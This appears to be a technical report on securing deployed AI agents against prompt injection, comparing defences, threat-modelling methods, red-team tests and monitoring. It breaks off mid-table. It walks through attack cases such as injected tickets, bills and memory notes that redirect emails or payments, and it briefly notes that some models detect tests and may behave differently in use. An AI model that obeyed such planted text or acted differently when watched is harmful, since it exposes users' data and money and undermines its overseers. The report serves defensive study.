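The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from three of AgentDojo's four settings and combined them with every attacker goal. The adaptive attack targeted the one part of Progent that relies on a model's judgement. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the rules. The researchers ran the whole study three times and averaged the results.

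| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall, unlike the adaptive attacks on model-reliant defences. Narisetty and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker can get past Progent only by obtaining a new permission or achieving the goal with permissions the agent already has, which is harder than disguising a piece of text.

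They are right to call the evidence preliminary. They wrote the adaptive attack by hand as a single template and didn't refine it against the defence. Its milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one. The workspace tasks don't test Progent, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. Without those tasks, the three means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

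With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss of utility with GPT-4o. A small model is probably worse at writing rules that allow everything a task requires, so a company that wants to run Progent with a small model to save money should not rely on the GPT-4o results.

### When the attack uses the right tool

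Narisetty and colleagues left open whether an attacker could succeed using only permitted actions. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had studied a version of that problem a month earlier. Its benchmark has 40 tasks in which the user leaves some details to a document, as in a request to pay the latest electricity bill. An attacker adds to the bill an instruction to send a service charge to another account. The agent needs its payment tool for the real bill, so a rule that merely allows the tool would not stop the second payment.

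ARGUS records everything the agent reads and marks passages that make unsupported claims or give instructions unrelated to the task. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, ARGUS traces each detail of the action back to the text that supports it. ARGUS allows the action only if it stays within the user's request and unmarked text is enough to justify it.

Across 320 cases, which paired each of the 40 tasks with eight kinds of attack, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. A simpler defence that removed unneeded tools let 8.8% of attacks succeed and cut task completion to 65.0%. During attacks, the agent completed fewer tasks with ARGUS (34.1%) than with no defence (38.4%).

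The adaptive test was demanding because the attack writers received the full design of ARGUS, its prompts and a record of why each attack had failed, and then rewrote their attacks. The success rate rose only to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from attacks hidden in messages between agents, which succeeded six times in 40, up from one. Such messages normally pass on claims about what a user wants, so a false claim is hard to distinguish from a real one. But the researchers ran each rewritten attack only once, and a real attacker could keep revising.

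ARGUS is partly a model-reliant defence because language models make its judgements, including which passages to mark, although software holds back the action until the checks are complete. It also can't tell whether a document is genuine. In one test, a forged invoice gave the attacker's account as the only payment destination. All the evidence agreed, and the payment went through. Weng and colleagues recommend signed records and checks on who issued a document. A company could also use these measures to protect payments made by people.

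### What an existing agent would need

Narisetty and colleagues sorted several of these defences by whether a company can add them to an agent without modifying the agent. The summary below combines their account with those of the developers.

| Control | Change to an existing agent |
|---|---|
| Progent as a proxy | No change to the code, but the company has to redirect the agent's connections through Progent |
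| Progent as a library | A few lines of code |
| ClawGuard | No change to the model or infrastructure |
| FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework | A configuration setting and labels on the tools, for agents built with that framework |
| FIDES elsewhere | The agent has to adopt the FIDES planner, the part that decides on each step |
| ARGUS | A new layer inside the software that runs the agent |
| Separate reader and actor agents | A redesign, with the tools divided between two agents |
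| CaMeL | A rewrite of the agent |

Narisetty and colleagues consider adding such controls to existing agents a solved problem, at least in prototype. That is true of the code, but somebody still has to write or check the rules and find out which legitimate tasks they block. The proxy also covers only tools that the agent reaches through MCP servers, not those built into the agent itself. If the shop's developers wrote the mail tool, the assistant's most dangerous tool, directly into the harness, the proxy would not check it, and they would have to use the library version.

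## Redrawing the threat model of an agent in service

To choose among these controls, a company has to know what its agent can now read and do. The original threat model, if there is one, may be out of date. The online shop's support assistant, for example, started with three tools. Suppose the shop has since connected a courier's server through MCP, let the assistant save notes between sessions and moved it to a newer model. These changes give outsiders more ways to influence the assistant, even though nobody redesigned it.

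### What a reassessment adds

A first threat model describes a newly designed system, while a reassessment must also establish how the system has changed and which old assumptions still hold. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, an undated guide to a threat-modelling method for AI agents, includes steps for both. It divides the work into ten phases, starting with the system's business purpose and ending with a written record for the next review.

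In Phase 2, analysts inventory every component, including models, data stores, tools and outside connections, and trace how data moves between them. At the shop, they would add the saved notes as a data store and the courier's server as an outside connection.

Analysts following the guide also write down their assumptions about the business and its users (Phase 1), how components behave (Phase 2) and where the system trusts data without checking it (Phase 4). In Phase 10 they archive the threat model with its date, scope and changes since the last version, so that later analysts can compare versions. If an older agent has no such archive, its analyst would have to infer the builders' assumptions from the design, and could start with the ones that failed in EchoLeak, such as the belief that company mail is safe to read.

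A company that bought its agent usually can't check the code for protections. When it can't, analysts following the guide treat every protection as only planned unless the vendor has attested to it or an outside auditor has confirmed it. This rule is demanding, given how little Staufer and colleagues found in vendors' public documents, but it keeps a company from counting protections that may not exist.

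Each remaining risk needs a named owner, preferably someone on the business side, and a review date. The guide suggests monthly reviews for critical risks, quarterly for high, twice a year for medium and once a year for low.

### Events that should reopen the question

The guide also lists events that should prompt an update, including new agents, tools, integrations or regulations, security incidents and near-misses, and significant changes in the threats. It recommends a review at least every quarter even without such an event. For several kinds of change, it names the phase at which to restart so that analysts don't have to repeat the whole process.

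| Change at the shop | Old assumption in doubt | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| It connects the courier's server | Its own developers write every tool description | Phase 2, architecture |
| It lets the assistant save notes | A restart removes whatever a ticket put in the prompt | Phase 2, architecture |
| It changes the model | The model obeys the warning in its prompt as it did in the original tests | Phase 2, if the new model counts as a new component |
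| Its developers rewrite the check on the mail tool | The tool can reach only the customer who opened the ticket | Phase 8, code validation |
| Researchers publish an attack on its ticket filter | The filter's test score reflects real attacks | None named |

The last row exposes a gap in the guide, because a published attack may make a protection much less useful without changing any component. Analysts could reasonably restart at Phase 7, where they rate how effective each protection is. For instance, the results of Nasr and colleagues should have led companies to lower their ratings for prompt warnings and detectors.

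Some changes happen without anyone at the company making them. For example, the courier could alter its tool's description, or the assistant could save a false note. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, recommends recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each tool's description when the company approves it and checking the fingerprint at every call. Any change to the description would then require a new approval. Schneider acknowledges that a server could still pass this check if it changed what the tool does but kept the description the same, so the company would also need to limit the tool's permissions and network access. For long-term memory, Schneider suggests blocking ordinary writes and requiring explicit, audited updates, but this would make an agent that takes its own notes much less convenient.

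Frequent triggers for redrawing the threat model could also overwhelm a small security team. Researchers disclosed three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on a single day. Under the guide, analysts go through a short checklist for small updates and re-examine only what the change affects.

### Six kinds of threat at every boundary

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is a classic method for ordinary software. Analysts typically draw a diagram of the system and check each part, or each boundary that data crosses, for six kinds of threat. Where a customer's ticket enters the assistant's prompt, they might note these:

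- **Spoofing:** someone opens a ticket in another customer's name.
- **Tampering:** someone alters a ticket after the customer has sent it.
- **Repudiation:** the logs can't show whether an employee or a ticket caused an email.
- **Information disclosure:** a reply contains another customer's order.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of long tickets stops the assistant from working.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a customer's words trigger a tool that only staff may use.

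The last category covers prompt injection reasonably well. The main complaint about STRIDE, which Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) make in *Securing Agentic AI*, is that it treats a system's architecture as static. On the shop's diagram, the ticket queue holds data, the employee gives instructions and the mail tool carries them out. With an agent, these roles can change during a task because an injected ticket can act as an instruction.

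In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) adds that STRIDE does not explicitly cover how agents affect one another. Huang finds similar gaps in five other established methods, including the privacy-focused LINDDUN.

Schneider imagines a STRIDE review of an office assistant to illustrate the problem. The mailbox has access controls, a filter screens the documents the assistant retrieves, only authorised people can change its standing instructions, and every tool has a permission check. Each component passes the review, but an attack like EchoLeak could still succeed because it moves through all of them while each does its normal job.

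The example is weaker evidence against STRIDE than it seems. The imagined reviewer accepts that the assistant places no direct trust in retrieved content, but EchoLeak worked because Copilot followed instructions in a retrieved email. A more sceptical reviewer could have found the flaw by questioning that assumption. Schneider also grants that STRIDE reveals such an attack when analysts apply it to the whole path instead of to separate components.

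Critics of STRIDE mostly want to supplement it. Huang considers it a good starting point that needs extra categories for AI. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) first applied STRIDE to every element of a planned healthcare assistant. They then added threats from OWASP's list for LLM applications and from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and arranged the results into paths an attacker could follow.

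### Seven layers and two catalogues

Huang proposed MAESTRO in February 2025 on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. Analysts using it divide an agent into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the people and other agents it deals with at the top. The work has six steps:

1. Assign each part of the system to a layer.
2. Go through a list of threats for each layer.
3. Look for attacks that cross layers.
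4. Rate the likelihood and impact of each threat.
5. Plan protections against the most serious ones.
6. Put them in place, watch for new threats and update the model.

In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an attacker uses a weakness in the infrastructure that runs an agent to gain access to the agent's data store and plant false data there. The model then learns from that data in its next update. Someone reviewing only the infrastructure would find the first weakness but might underestimate how far the damage could spread.

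The seven lists contain about 50 threats, many of which have little to do with a company that buys its model from a supplier. Surprisingly, none of the lists includes prompt injection, which appears only in a later set of examples, as a way to get past a chatbot's safety filters. The lists do include related threats, such as attackers manipulating an agent's goals or making it misuse tools. The later guide to MAESTRO puts prompt injection first among the threats to the model.

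OWASP supplies catalogues that analysts can use with any of these methods. Its agentic threat list has 15 entries, and its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, selects the most serious risks. This Top 10 is separate from the one for LLM applications, which prompt injection heads. Schneider gives all ten agentic risks:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
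- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure inter-agent communication
- cascading failures
- human-agent trust exploitation
- rogue agents

An injected ticket would come under goal hijack, a poisoned tool description under supply chain vulnerabilities, and an assistant that grants refunds just to close tickets under rogue agents. A catalogue like this helps analysts remember threats they might overlook. But the shop can't learn from it that the false note from Monday's ticket will matter when an employee emails the courier on Friday.

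In May 2026 OWASP also matched the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard under which outside auditors certify agents. OWASP cautions that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", and it found eight gaps in the standard. One is that the standard doesn't require a way to shut off a compromised agent. The standard changes every quarter. According to Schneider, it has since added optional evidence on signed messages between agents, which covers one of the gaps, and has retired a requirement that OWASP's document still cites. A company that relies on such a mapping therefore has to recheck it as well as the agent.

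### Tracing a path from input to harm

Scenario methods start from an attacker's goal. In Schneider's method, analysts describe each scenario in a sentence that names the attacker, their goal and the harm that would follow. They then trace the attack through five zones: the agent's inputs, its planning, its tools, its memory and its messages to other agents. They turn the most serious scenarios into attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and branches below showing which steps are required and which are alternatives.

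Nagaraja and Bahsi add defences and scores to such trees. Their healthcare assistant consults patient records and outside services, and they consider three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and cutting off access to them. Each path has preconditions that give the attacker a foothold, followed by the attack itself. To estimate how easy a step is, they use a formula from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for software flaws:

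E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors measure how close the attacker has to be to the system (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether another person has to do something (UI). A higher score means an easier attack. When a step has no score of its own, Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow one from a similar published flaw. They use the highest score among several steps if any one of them is enough, because the attacker can choose the easiest, and the lowest score if the attacker needs all of them.

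For prompt injection, they list five ways to gain control of what reaches the model, with scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest therefore sets the score for the preconditions at 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding the impact of manipulated medical advice gives

3.89 + (6.42 × 0.56) ≈ 7.49

which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

The method is more useful for comparing defences. Securing all five ways in lowers the path's ease score from 3.89 to 1.62, while protecting only the injection step lowers it to 2.22. Doing both still gives 1.62, because the harder stage determines the result. An analyst can therefore see where further spending would stop reducing the score.

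The scores deserve less confidence. Many of the paths score about 7.5, so the totals barely rank the threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of serious, network-based attacks and to the coarseness of CVSS. The calculation is also generous to defences that rely on the model. Fenced fields that separate instructions from data are rated as making an injection much more complex at the lowest level of cost, yet Nasr and colleagues defeated spotlighting, a similar defence, almost every time.

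Another rule can make a system look safer than it is. A majority vote among the preconditions determines the complexity of the injection step, and a tie counts as high complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, but higher complexity lowers the score. In one of their examples, securing one of two ways in makes the injection step look harder, although the attacker could still use the other.

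The shop couldn't copy the published tree either. The tree lists five ways in: a stolen login, an infected computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key and an intercepted connection. An outsider can write to the support assistant without any of these, because the shop invites customers to open tickets. The tree includes indirect injection, but only after one of the five has succeeded. The shop's analysts would have to add the ticket queue as a sixth way in.

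### Two methods applied to the support assistant

MAESTRO and Schneider's scenario method differ most in where an analyst looks for threats. With MAESTRO, the shop would first assign the parts of its changed assistant to layers, then consult Huang's list for each layer.

| Layer | Part of the shop's system | A threat from Huang's list |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | The newer model | A hidden trigger changes its behaviour |
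| Data operations | Tickets, orders and saved notes | Someone alters stored data |
| Agent frameworks | The harness | A library it uses contains malicious code |
| Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the harness | An intruder moves from one system to another |
| Evaluation and observability | Logs of the assistant's work | The logs expose private data |
| Security and compliance | A detector that screens tickets | An attacker evades the detector |
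| Agent ecosystem | Employees, customers and the courier | Someone makes the assistant misuse a tool |

In this review, the shop finds several problems that have little to do with tickets. The logs, for example, may hold copies of every order the assistant has looked up, and more employees may be able to read the logs than the order database. The shop also considers the supplier of the new model and the libraries in the harness.

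However, the table splits up the most worrying attack, the false courier address saved in the assistant's notes. It lists the ticket that plants the address, the note and the later email as threats in different rows. An analyst should connect them in MAESTRO's third step, but Huang's general categories, such as privilege escalation and data leakage, help little in working out the sequence.

Schneider's eight steps begin with the sequence. In the first three, the shop maps the assistant to the five zones, lists the ways in and follows a realistic attack from each. One such attack is the false courier address. In the fourth step, this becomes an attack tree with four conditions, all of which the attacker needs:

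1. The attacker's text reaches the assistant through a ticket, a delivery note or the courier's tool description.
2. The assistant acts on the text immediately or saves it as a note and acts on it later.
3. The assistant can read other customers' orders.
4. The assistant can email an address that the attacker controls.

In the fifth and sixth steps, the shop matches each condition to OWASP's risks and uses the AIUC-1 requirements to find possible protections. For memory and context poisoning, for instance, the requirements include testing, filtering and logging. The shop might also decide to let the mail tool send messages only to the customer who opened the ticket.

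The seventh step is to ask how each protection could fail, and asking this reveals a serious flaw. When an employee asks the assistant to send the courier a list of deliveries, there is no ticket, and so no customer for the mail tool to check against. The developers would have to make an exception for the courier. If the exception took the courier's address from the assistant's notes, the attacker would receive the list. Keeping the address in a setting that only staff can change would prevent this.

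In the last step, the shop checks each session for the lethal trifecta. This check, like the Agents Rule of Two, could miss the same attack unless the shop treats saved notes as untrusted.

Schneider's method has the opposite weakness to MAESTRO's, because analysts find only the paths they think of. A team preoccupied with tickets might never consider the logs. Schneider's last step therefore includes going through MAESTRO's seven layers to look for omissions. This order seems sensible for an older agent, because tracing a few paths soon shows whether outsiders can reach anything valuable, and the layers then help analysts find what they missed. But a different team could have found the logs with the scenario method or the false note with MAESTRO.

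### Whether any method finds more real flaws

None of the works that set out these methods reports a trial in which similar teams applied different methods to the same agent and researchers counted the flaws that later testing confirmed. Such a trial could show whether one method works better than another. Huang argues from gaps in older methods, and Schneider from consulting experience and examples. Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed a design, so their attack paths are predictions about a system that nobody attacked.

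Zambare and colleagues come closer, because they used MAESTRO on a working prototype that monitors a computer network. They confirmed two attacks. In one, replayed network traffic overloaded the agent and delayed its updates. In the other, changes to a log file corrupted the agent's memory of past events. They conclude that MAESTRO is viable for practical use, which is a fair reading of a successful trial on one agent. But the two attacks, a denial of service and a case of tampering, both fall within STRIDE's six categories, so the trial doesn't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, which they call inadequate for such systems.

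For now, the choice between methods rests on arguments about what each makes an analyst look at. A company whose staff are trained in STRIDE has no empirical reason to abandon it, provided they follow attacks across the whole system and add the threats specific to agents.

### NIST's work on agents

A US government standard could eventually give companies a common basis for these reviews. In February, NIST set out its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols for agents, and research security and how agents prove their identity. NIST also asked for public comments on agent security by 9 March.

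*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarises the more than 80 substantive replies NIST received. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing guidance to agents instead of creating a separate system. Respondents broadly treated indirect prompt injection as the main threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike (a security company) and others wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, so that safety does not depend on the model refusing.

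Many also recommended least privilege, isolation and human oversight that increases with the stakes. Okta and several other companies wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity. Some of these companies sell the products they recommend, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among disinterested experts. Trade associations generally asked for voluntary guidance. ACT, which represents app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a large cloud provider.

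Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing US federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, which bears directly on when to reopen a threat model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers a definition that does. It covers significant actions that break an operator's rules or controls when neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take them. The document mainly concerns training and evaluating highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

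In that title, "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" and doesn't indicate what the systems can do. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the older term with the new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies now use it in new documents.

The NIST project most relevant to an agent already in service is a set of control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a ready-made selection of security controls with guidance on applying them. NIST is drawing the controls from SP 800-53, its general catalogue, and plans separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. The shop could compare its own controls with those in such an overlay.

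Neither agent overlay is available yet. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system, in January 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* page, last updated on 20 October, still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases.

NIST has made more progress on vocabulary. On 9 November, it released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft, classifies attacks by factors such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. The taxonomy may help analysts describe threats consistently, but a company can't use it as a list of required controls.

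Wallsten and Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard, even a voluntary one, as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. They also expect government buyers and insurers to include it in their requirements. If they are right, a company that keeps a dated record of its assumptions and reviews will find it easier to show what it knew about an agent and when.

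## Testing an agent in service and deciding what to change

A threat model describes how an attack could work. In its review, the online shop predicted, for example, that a customer's ticket could make the support assistant save a false address for the courier, and that the assistant would later email a list of deliveries there. To find out whether its assistant would do this, the shop needs a test with a defined starting point, an attack, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded.

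### Threat snapshots

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, describe a format for such tests, the threat snapshot. It captures an agent at one moment and has three parts:

- **The agent's state:** what the agent does, what point it has reached, and the full prompt its model would receive at that point if nobody were attacking.
- **The attack's route and goal:** how the attacker's text gets into the prompt, and what the attacker wants the model to do.
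- **A scoring rule:** a way to rate the model's output from 0 to 1 by how fully it achieves the attacker's goal.

The harness sends the model everything it needs on each call, so one moment is enough for a test. A tester can save the prompt from that moment, insert the attack and run the model once, without rebuilding the rest of the agent.

The false courier address needs two snapshots, because the attack works in two sessions.

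| | Saving the address | Using the address |
|---|---|---|
| State | The assistant has just opened a ticket | In a new session, an employee has asked the assistant to email the courier |
| Route | The ticket | The saved note |
| Goal | Save the attacker's address as the courier's | Send the list to the attacker |
| Score of 1 if | The new note contains the attacker's address | The call to the mail tool contains the attacker's address |

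Bazinska and colleagues estimate the risk of such a chain by taking the lowest score among its snapshots. They call this a lower bound because an attacker may have other chains available, but for the chain itself it is closer to an upper bound. Suppose the ticket plants the address in 60% of attempts and a planted address misdirects the email in 50%. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of attempts, well below the lower score of 50%. The shop would get a better estimate for this chain by multiplying the rates or running the attack from start to finish.

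### Which models resisted attacks better

Bazinska and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Lakera, used threat snapshots to compare 34 models. They built ten imaginary applications, such as a travel planner that reads websites, and gave each one three levels of protection. They then recruited 947 people to attack the applications in an online game, which produced 194,331 different attacks. From these, the researchers selected 210 of the most effective, 21 for each application. They ran each attack five times at every level of protection, which gave 3,150 scored outputs for each model.

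Several traits went with better or worse security:

- **Reasoning:** Most models resisted attacks better when they reasoned step by step before answering. The exceptions were two very small models, which did worse.
- **Size:** Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off, and only modestly safer when it was on. The best result came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.
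- **Access to weights:** Models that companies keep private generally did better than those anyone can download. But suppliers often put extra filters around their private models, so this was partly a comparison of services.
- **Capability:** Newer and more capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, came only eighth and 14th.

The models' ranking also changed with the kind of attack, so the shop should give more weight to results for hidden instructions that trigger a tool than to a model's overall rank.

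The finding on reasoning is the firmest, because it comes from comparing each model with itself. The advantage of newer models is less certain. Players wrote the attacks against seven models, and the researchers kept the ones that worked best on those seven. Most of the 34 models never faced an attacker who adapted to them, so some may have scored well because the attacks suited older models. The study also didn't measure how well the models did ordinary work, and suppliers have since replaced many of them.

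The published version of this benchmark would make a company's agent look more secure than it is, because the researchers withheld their best attacks to prevent misuse. Those attacks had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the ones they released.

### Measuring an attack at several stages

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) applied threat snapshots to a complete agent in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and Lakera, tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from a user's documents and the web. The assistant always summarises its sources first, then refines the summary with further searches, and finally produces the report.

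The researchers wrote 22 scenarios. In eight, the user attacks the assistant directly, and in the other 14 the attack is in material that the assistant retrieves. They prepared 21 attacks for each scenario, of which 20 were adapted to it and one was a baseline, and ran each attack five times:

22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310

The 2,310 test cases are runs of the assistant covering 462 combinations of scenario and attack. The researchers scored every run after each of the three stages, for a total of 6,930 measurements.

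| Source of the attack | Mean score after the first summary | Mean score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved material | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| The user | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Testing only the final report would have shown a fairly low score for attacks in retrieved material, but not that the first stage was much easier to fool and that later editing removed part of the damage. A developer who didn't know this might drop the refinement stage to save money, which would remove some protection. The first-stage score matters even more for an agent that can act before it finishes, because later editing can't undo actions such as sending an email.

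Ghosh and colleagues write that the two later stages reduced the risk from retrieved material by 68% and 65%. Those figures fit the other results only if they are the shares of risk that remained after each stage, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17. Each stage therefore removed about a third of the risk that reached it.

The attacks in the table differed in their goals as well as their source, so the table doesn't establish that attacks from users are inherently more persistent. In half of the scenarios with a hostile user, the user asked about making methamphetamine, and an editor has no reason to cut that material from a report on the subject. Many of the attacks in retrieved material tried to add an unrelated link or phrase, which editing is likely to remove. An attack that subtly changed a relevant fact might be more likely to survive.

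In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one attack succeeded. The researchers then chose a few scenarios in which the assistant had often inserted unwanted links or phrases, and added a warning to the prompt of the last stage. The attacks' mean score fell by about half, but each of these attacks still succeeded fully at least once. The researchers did not check whether the warning made the reports less useful.

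A language model did much of the scoring. In a sample of 99 final reports, it matched a person's score exactly 76.8% of the time, and on average it slightly underestimated the attacks. The shop can avoid most of this error by using ordinary code to check which address is in a note or a call to the mail tool.

### How an 11% success rate became 81%

In January 2025 a team at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, showed how quickly a test result can lose its value. NIST says the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the work and uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

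The team used AgentDojo to test the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The team then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, developing them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and testing them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those settings.

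The model was the same in both tests, so the original 11% reflected the weakness of the old attacks. An old success rate is best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, and it can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. If the shop finds a two-year-old report that gives a rate of 11% for its assistant, it needs to know which attacks the testers used and whether they adapted them. It can't assume the true rate is now 81%, because that figure is for one model from 2024.

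The team also found that an average success rate can hide the most serious risks. The mean across five attacker goals was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage. When the team tried each attack 25 times, the mean rose to 80%. The shop should therefore record a result for each goal and the number of attempts.

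### Government tests since 2025

CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo, including new attacker goals such as running a malicious program on the user's computer. About a year later, it helped analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

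Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A company testing an older agent is therefore better off starting with attacks that have beaten a strong recent model than with a collection that once beat a weak one. The result also strengthens the doubt about Bazinska and colleagues' ranking, since attacks written for weaker models may be a poor test of stronger ones.

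CAISI now has its own private test, HijackEval, which it used in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). Agents in the test handle simulated emails, calendars and documents. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, then used the most effective one for each combination of goal and route. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

A static test would have ended there with a perfect score. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model, and counted how many candidate attacks the system had tried as its success rate rose. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other downloadable models tested but fewer than the private US models. The count measures how much work an attacker has to do, which a single success rate does not. However, the adaptive test covered only one goal and one route, and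 CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other downloadable models.

### What a clean result cannot show

An agent may still have a flaw even if every attack in a test fails. In three of Ghosh and colleagues' scenarios, for example, no attack succeeded in 105 runs. The rule of thumb that gave a limit of 3/649 for Cheng and Tsao's test gives 3/105 here, or about 2.9%, which again applies only to attacks of the same kind. But those runs were 21 attacks run five times each, and repeating a failed attack adds less information than trying a new one. If the repeats added nothing, the limit would be 3/21, or about 14%.

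The system under test may also differ from the one in service, which can make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Ghosh and colleagues put their attacks straight into the search results, which isolates the model's weakness, but in real use the search might never have found the malicious document. A test copy of the shop's assistant might instead look safer than the real one if it had no saved notes and used an imitation of the courier's server.

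Even the same model can behave differently in a different setting. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that tests through a commercial service might give different results. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues note that some models can detect a test, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies add in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that minor changes in wording can affect the results of current tests. They say such limitations can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

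That judgement is fair for a model's resistance to persuasion but too pessimistic for some parts of an agent. If the shop changes the mail tool to take the courier's address only from a setting that staff control, developers can read the code and check that no saved note can affect the address, without estimating a success rate for every possible ticket. They still have to look for other ways to send mail, but that is easier than predicting how a model will respond to any text.

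### Monitoring an agent in service

Since testing will miss some attacks, a company also has to monitor what the agent does in real use. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean recording everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right, so failed tool calls can be an early warning.

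This works best when software outside the model limits what the agent may do. If the shop's mail tool refuses unknown addresses, each refusal leaves a record, and several refusals following tickets from the same customer would be worth investigating. But if the tool accepts any address, the first successful attack looks like an ordinary email.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use a fictional purchasing agent to describe a similar problem. An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing things it is allowed to do. The agencies therefore recommend recording what information an agent retrieved as well as which tools it used. The shop could then trace a misdirected email to a saved note, and the note to a ticket. They also advise running agents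 where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

Monitoring is difficult in practice. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 experts from outside government. The experts reported a lack of trusted standards, records scattered across different systems, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Monitoring can also invade privacy, because a full log of the shop's assistant would contain customers' messages and orders. Their report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many attacks monitoring catches.

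Operators also need to plan how they will respond to problems that monitoring finds. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an agent that departs from its expected behaviour could return to an earlier version or switch to a read-only mode. The shop could let its assistant keep drafting replies but have staff send them. After a memory attack, staff would also have to delete the false note.

### Official advice on keeping, changing or withdrawing an agent

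Once a company knows how its agent can fail, it can remove a capability, add controls outside the model, redesign the agent, monitor it more closely or withdraw it. David C's article of December 2025 and the joint guidance both cover these options. Six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the guidance, which CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced on 1 May. The NCSC, which published David C's article, is also one of the six, so the two documents are not entirely independent.

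| Option | David C | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | Lower the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading | Grant the minimum access, and reduce access and autonomy after failures |
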